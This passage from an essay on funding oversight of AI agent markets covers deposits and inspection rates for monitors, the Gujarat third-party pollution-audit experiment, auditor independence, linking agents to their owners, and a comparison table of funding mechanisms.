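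Inspecting only some of the work saves money, but the monitor then needs more to lose. Suppose it earns 3,000 credits a month and spends 2,500 on the work, which leaves a profit of 500. If it does nothing, an inspection will certainly expose it, and it will lose both the month's pay and a deposit D. With a probability q of inspection, doing nothing earns it on average

(1 − q) × 3,000 − q × D

To make honest work more profitable, the deposit must exceed 9,500 credits when q is 20 percent, but only 2,000 when q is 50 percent. Large deposits favour large companies, so a fund that wants small monitoring firms to compete for the work may have to pay for more inspections.

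Honest monitors need a way to appeal, since even a good one would fail the 20-fraud test about 4 percent of the time. The draft standard has no appeals process. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and they suggest reputations or deposits for valuable jobs. A fund could add appeals by making the evaluator a program that waits for objections and then follows the decision of a panel. But the fund would have to set the job's deadline late enough for appeals to finish. If an appeal ran past the deadline, anyone could trigger a refund and the monitor would lose its pay, so an objector could win just by delaying.

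A victim may discover a fraud months after the monitor missed it, so the fund could hold back part of the monitor's payment. If it kept 20 percent of each month's 3,000 credits for six months, then after the first six months it would have 3,600 credits to draw on for missed frauds. The monitor would probably charge more because it would have to wait for that money. Paying only after the work is done, as Optimism does for software projects, shifts even more of the cost onto the provider.

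### Auditors who depend on their clients

Audits create another problem if the agents choose and pay their own auditors. An agent that wants a clean report will prefer a lenient auditor, so strict auditors will lose business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

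Before the experiment, auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

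Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. The change was especially clear for particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot from factory boilers. The table shows the share of particulate readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
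|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where they were randomly assigned and rechecked. The improvement therefore did not come just from hiring more honest people. The researchers introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

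Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of this effect is less certain than the fall in false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction was about half as large.

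Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator was much more likely to penalize extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit. Honest audits of AI agents would likewise change little unless somebody acted on them. A marketplace could expel an agent that failed, or an insurer could raise the agent's premium.

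The researchers paid the auditors from funds they had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test how to raise the money. Gujarat found a permanent source when it adopted the reform in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random and factories pay a fixed amount, much like a levy. India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear. They provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but they also let companies hire auditors themselves and leave payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few officials to act on audit reports.

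An agent market could copy Gujarat's system cheaply. If an audit cost 10 credits, auditing all 100 agents would cost 1,000, and rechecking 20 of them would cost another 200. A program could assign auditors at random, using numbers that no participant could predict. The people who recheck the work should not compete for the same audits, and they should use different AI models from the auditors, because two copies of one model might miss the same flaw.

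The way a fund divides its money can also undermine auditors' independence. Under quadratic funding, agents decide which auditors receive contributions, so an auditor that gave many agents failing results would lose both their contributions and the matching funds. The same could happen under Lindahl pricing if each agent chose how to divide its budget among several services. Agents could safely use these methods to decide how much to spend on audits in total, as long as they could not choose who audits them.

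### Linking agents to their principals

A fund may also need to know which agents belong to the same principal. Chan and colleagues describe identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent ID could store this link along with other information, such as the agent's safety certificates.

Each running copy of an agent would have its own ID, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and instructions. A principal with ten copies would have ten IDs, and a fund could count them as one payer only if it could trace all ten to that principal. Even then, one owner might count as several payers by registering several companies.

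In 2026, systems for registering agents are further along than systems for identifying their owners. An Ethereum standard called ERC-8004, which gives agents identities and records of their reputation, went live in January. RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents, advertises more than 150,000 registered agents. But the related escrow standard identifies each party only by a wallet address, which can belong to a person, an agent, a program or an organisation. One person can own many addresses, so the number of registrations is weak evidence of the number of principals. Chan and colleagues found similar gaps in older systems, where many online services identified users only by pseudonyms and agents had no standard way to verify who was behind one another.

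A refundable deposit makes false identities more expensive without charging honest agents a fee. Suppose each identity requires a deposit of 1,000 credits, which could otherwise earn 5 percent a year. An honest principal gives up about 4 credits a month in interest. A fraudster needs 55 identities to claim almost the whole match under quadratic funding, and so must deposit 55,000 credits and give up about 229 a month. The lost interest alone would not deter a fraud worth 2,970 credits. But if the fund confiscates the deposits of fraudsters it catches, even a 5 percent chance of detection makes the fraud unprofitable.

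The deposit would also keep out honest principals that cannot spare 1,000 credits and, like a registration fee, those with too little to gain. It is therefore better suited to identities that agents already need to trade.

### The cost to privacy

Linking agents to their principals could expose a company's business dealings. On a public ledger, anyone who learned which addresses belonged to a company could see its suppliers and how much it paid them. A trusted intermediary could hold the principals' names, as in the licence-plate registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe, but the intermediary would be a valuable target for thieves and governments.

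A fund can count payers by checking only that each principal appears once, which a zero-knowledge proof could show without revealing names. But somebody has to be able to find the principal to collect a fine or a debt larger than the deposit. A fund could therefore keep names out of its own records and let a court or arbitrator obtain them from the intermediary if the deposit doesn't cover the damage.

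Privacy technology can fail, and thieves use it too. Two other privacy services, Railgun and Privacy Pools, rely on the same weakened cryptography as Tornado Cash. The thief who robbed Chainflip sent the money through Tornado Cash to make it harder to trace. A market that let agents hide all their payments would protect honest companies from their competitors but also make stolen safety funds much harder to recover.

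### What each funding mechanism needs

Every mechanism needs some way to check that the service works. The table shows what else each one needs.

| Mechanism | Money to hold | Other facts to verify | One identity per principal | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | Contributions until delivery | None | No | No |
| Peer sanctions | Deposits to cover fines | Who has paid | Yes, or a fined principal can start again | No |
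| Assurance contract | Pledges until the deadline, then until delivery | Whether pledges reached the target | No, if every signer pays in full | No |
| Assurance contract with refund bonus | Pledges and the bonus budget | Whether pledges reached the target | Yes, or a principal can block the contract and collect the bonus | Usually, to guarantee the bonus |
| Quadratic funding | Contributions and the match | Whether projects are genuine and donors independent | Yes | Yes, about 99 percent of the cost in the example |
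| Lindahl pricing | Payments until delivery | Each agent's stakes | No, because splitting a business does not lower its bill | No |
| Clarke tax | Payments and the surplus | None, if agents report honestly | Yes, or one principal's agents can collude | No, but the surplus must leave the group |
| Programs that read one another | Each agent's payment | Whether the published program controls the money | Yes, to know who must take part | No |
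| Levy on sales | Fees until delivery | Each agent's sales | No at a flat rate, yes at a progressive one | No |
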